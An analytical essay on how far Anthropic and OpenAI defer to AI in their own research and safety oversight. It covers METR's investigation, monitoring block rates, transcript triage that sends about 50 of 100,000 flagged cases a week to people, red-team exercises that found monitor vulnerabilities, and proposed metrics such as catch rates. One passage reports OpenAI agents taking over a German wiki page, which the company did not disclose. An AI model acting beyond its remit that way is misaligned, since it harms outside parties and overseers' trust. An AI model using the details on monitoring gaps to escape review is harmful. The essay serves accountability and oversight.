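Anthropic could estimate how much of its AI research is autonomous in practice by taking a random sample of 100 AL4 tasks and checking what the supervisor looked at and whether it could have exposed an error. If in 30 of them the supervisor had looked at nothing that could have exposed an error, about 8% of the company's AI research (30% of 26%) would be autonomous in practice. With a sample of that size, the true figure could be anywhere between about 5% and 10%, but that range would still be much more informative than zero.

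### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on much deeper access than outsiders usually get. The work ran for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). According to METR's summary, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the material it could see included benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power, staff surveys, counts of code changes, spending on agents and internal documents about autonomous research. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

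METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. The estimate from Anthropic's own benchmark index was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Infobae reports that METR also warned that the index might exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

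A developer that moves twice as fast has half as long to examine each step, unless it also doubles the number of reviewers or their efficiency.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and that fully autonomous contributions play a limited role, though METR saw some signs that this role would soon grow. Their account agrees with Anthropic's finding of no work at AL5. But both findings rely heavily on what Anthropic's staff say and write, and AI could be "assisting" a researcher whether she checks everything it gives her or nothing.

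The investigation also provides a rare comparison between a company's judgement of itself and an outside one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes an earlier estimate by Anthropic that the productivity gain it had observed among staff would have to be about ten times as large to double overall progress. Redwood Research was very sceptical and guessed that a fivefold speed-up of researchers' labour might be enough. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic still believed AI had not doubled the speed of its research.

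Two months later, METR put the pace at about twice the historical rate. Anthropic may still have been right in August, because its models improved in between and METR's figure includes causes other than AI. However, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied on the day METR published. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis of its pace, its position under the safety policy and new steps on safety and security (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

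Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removals and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, which is better than being given an edited report that appears complete.

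METR investigated whether progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration came from AI, and what might limit it. It did not study any of the five signs. But code changes, agent spending and internal research documents are much of what an evaluator would need to compute review coverage or trace a safety decision. METR's investigation suggests that an outsider can get access to such records if the company agrees, and could use them to study deference directly.

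### Thirty thousand agents and fifty cases a week

Anthropic's oversight figures come closer to the five signs. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor screened every action before it took effect, and that month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000.

Another system analyses the agents' activity afterwards. Mint reports that it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. The system therefore sends people about one transcript in every one or two million.

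Nobody could read 50 million transcripts, and most presumably record routine work, so filtering them makes sense. By the working test, Anthropic still defers to its monitors on the roughly 99,950 flagged transcripts that don't reach a person, except for any that staff examine on their own initiative. Because Anthropic designed the process this way and published the numbers, this deference is much easier to evaluate than deference that develops because a reviewer has stopped opening files.

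To evaluate it, one would need to know what the filter discards. If reviewers read a random sample of 300 dismissed transcripts and found none that were serious, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of dismissed transcripts were serious. But 1% of 100,000 is 1,000 cases a week, 20 times as many as people currently see. To show that the filter misses fewer than 50 a week, reviewers would have to read about 6,000 dismissed transcripts without finding a serious one. At ten minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours, or two and a half people working full-time for ten weeks, which seems feasible for a company that runs 30,000 agents.

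The block rate is as ambiguous as the override rate, because the monitor may be missing most of what it should stop. Outsiders have tested the monitoring at both companies. METR's *Updates* lists an exercise, published in March 2026, in which a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which people from METR and Redwood Research also found a number of vulnerabilities.

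These exercises are the right kind of test, because the attackers knew what they had done and could check whether the system detected it. They don't measure how well people handle the cases they receive. For Anthropic, the most useful addition would be a few planted transcripts among the weekly 50.

### What staff have said

Employees can describe things that logs don't record, such as whether they still understand their own projects. Anthropic's June report on AI that builds itself included remarks from internal discussions, published with permission and presented as individuals' views in May 2026. One employee said they had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

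An engineer who said this in a comprehension audit would probably fail. One person's remark can't show how common the experience is. But Anthropic chose which remarks to print and had little to gain from this one, so it is more credible than the praise for Claude printed alongside it.

A third employee said that colleagues used to help one another with small problems, and that each request Claude now answers is "a lost bid for human collaboration". This fits data from OpenAI, where posts have declined in one of the main channels researchers use to ask other teams for technical help. Attendance also fell at office hours held by several teams, one of which has stopped holding them.

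OpenAI considers this progress on a bottleneck, and it may well be. But a colleague who helps fix a script also learns what it does. If an agent fixes the script instead, one fewer person could later notice a mistake in it or explain it to an auditor. Neither company has measured whether this matters.

Staff are less reliable when they estimate their own productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. By October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered informal Slack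 polls with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A survey about deference should therefore ask concrete questions that employees can answer from memory or by looking at the file, such as "Did you open the transcripts behind this finding?"

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a statement asking the US government to help them pace AI progress.

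Criticising one's own industry in public can be risky, so these people are probably sincere. Neither company's chief executive dismissed the concern. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown, while Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own. But the protests and replies are about how fast and how dangerous AI development is, and they are poor evidence about deference to AI because a person's opinion of the pace doesn't show how carefully they read safety reports.

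### The five signs at each company

| Sign | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Human review time per AI-written change | No figure; agents run 3.1 workdays per human workday | No figure; eight times as much code per engineer, and human review a bottleneck |
| Override rate | An intervention in over half of successful tasks of 4–8 hours | Interventions falling for a year |
| Reconstructing safety decisions | No figure | No figure; remarks by individuals, and a warning in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card |
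| Safety judgments that rest on a model's verdict | No share; accounts of tests that models graded | No share; accounts of tests that models graded, and 50 of 100,000 flagged transcripts a week sent to people |
| Unread share | No figure | Counts of papers that agents wrote in research projects, but not of those that people read |

Both companies' figures suggest that the work to check has grown much faster than the hours available to check it. Anthropic's reviewers have become a bottleneck, while OpenAI's figures don't show whether its researchers have kept up. Both companies almost certainly have the records needed to calculate review coverage.

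OpenAI's and Anthropic's intervention figures aren't comparable, because OpenAI reports the share of successful long tasks with at least one intervention and Anthropic counts interventions per session. OpenAI's researchers still step in often, while Anthropic's do so less and less. Neither company reports a catch rate for its researchers, though Anthropic has measured one for testers of its coding tool. A natural next step would be to plant errors in the analyses that Anthropic's alignment researchers receive, to measure how many they catch.

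Neither company has published any measurement of whether its staff can reconstruct a safety decision. A developer could learn something from a very small trial, such as asking the people who made its last three release decisions to explain them without AI help.

Both companies have been fairly open about where models grade other models in safety judgments, but they don't report how many decisions would have changed if a grader had been wrong. Anthropic's June report describes an experiment that suggests why people might defer more to AI. Anthropic selected 129 moments when researchers had gone off course and asked Claude models what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time.

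Anthropic also ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A manager who saw only the earlier result might let Claude choose the next step by default, which would often replace good decisions with worse ones. To avoid this, someone would have to recognise whether the researcher had chosen well, and the judge could do so only because it knew the outcome.

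The unread share has the least evidence of all, because neither company has published a count of readers.

None of the workload figures separate safety teams from other staff. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. If safety researchers make up a tenth of that group, an overall ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday could mean that the safety team runs 1 and everyone else runs 3.3, or that the safety team runs 13 and everyone else runs 2. The difference will matter more as the work becomes more automated. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that such a system could also do alignment research.

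Anthropic does separate safety in its figures on computing power. In a sample week in July, safety work accounted for about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and about 12% of the power used for research that AI itself carried out. If the AI-run research is part of the total, safety work was about twice as automated as the rest, measured by computing power. For example, if AI-run research used 20 of every 100 units, it would account for 2.4 of the six safety units (40%) and 17.6 of the other 94 (19%). The ratio between these two percentages stays the same whatever number replaces the 20.

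That would be an important finding, because an unnoticed mistake can do the most damage in safety research. However, computing power is a crude measure of work, and some safety research needs mostly human thought. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* adds that Anthropic classed work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Ghaffary describes the safety share as going to monitoring. If so, part of the 12% may have been used to run monitors rather than to do research.

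Google's best-known figure is that AI generates 75% of its new code. That figure covers the entire company, so it can't show how Google DeepMind does its safety research. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. Because the assessment was about what the agents might do, Google could pass it even if its staff left most safety reports unread.

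### Who could supply the missing figures?

The companies could publish most of the missing figures themselves, but they have more reason to publish those that help sell their products. A high figure for agent use helps sell agents, but a low catch rate would not. OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, an essay about its business, uses the same 3.1 agent-workdays to illustrate how much more work customers might find worth doing.

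Companies don't always volunteer bad news, either. Fortune reported in September that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose it. OpenAI has since said it will regularly publish reports on unexpected behaviour by its models, and began with six. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes public evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

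McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. This is a good reason to hide what makes training more efficient, but a much weaker reason to hide how many planted errors reviewers caught, since a rival can't use that number to train a better model. METR's pilot with four companies, which dealt with the risk from misbehaving agents, supports the distinction. METR states that, apart from redactions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

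Staff privacy is harder to protect, because most of the five signs require someone to record what individuals do. Companies already use such data. Anthropic built its automation index partly from Slack messages, and METR saw records that attributed progress to particular people. Reporting only team totals would help, and OpenAI already omits data points with fewer than 50 users from one chart. But if a developer applied that rule everywhere, a safety team of 30 would disappear from the figures. An evaluator could avoid this by seeing the team's data in confidence and publishing only the result.

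Embedded evaluators could do that job, and both companies committed in September to accept them. Anthropic plans to host people from several organisations and give them access comparable to its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements like the ones Anthropic published. McCandlish describes this plan as separate from METR's investigation, which began earlier.

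To measure deference, evaluators would need access, and they would also have to choose which decisions to trace, plant errors without warning the reviewers, and publish the results. An evaluator working under the redaction terms of METR's investigation might be able to do everything except publish. A developer could solve this by agreeing beforehand not to redact certain numbers, such as the catch rate and the unread share for research behind a release.

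Evaluators also depend on the companies they examine. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But AI companies give it model access and free tokens, which METR says it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In August it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments, so it could presumably pay for tokens. It can't buy access to a company's internal records, so it still needs the developer's goodwill. Hosting several evaluators reduces this problem only if the developer can't replace the one most critical of it.

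Governments could require companies to disclose information they won't share voluntarily. Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reports for figures that would reveal a company's strategy, which would answer much of the objection about secrecy. The US Congress could also demand documents. thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should want to see METR's full report of about 100 pages.

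Existing law addresses some of this. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also regularly send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's emergency services office. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

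Neither law requires a developer to report how much of an assessment any person has read, or how often reviewers catch planted errors. A developer could send California a summary its model wrote, based on tests its model graded, and still meet the reporting requirement. Legislators could ask for each summary to include the share of the underlying research that somebody read in full and the share of planted errors that the readers caught.
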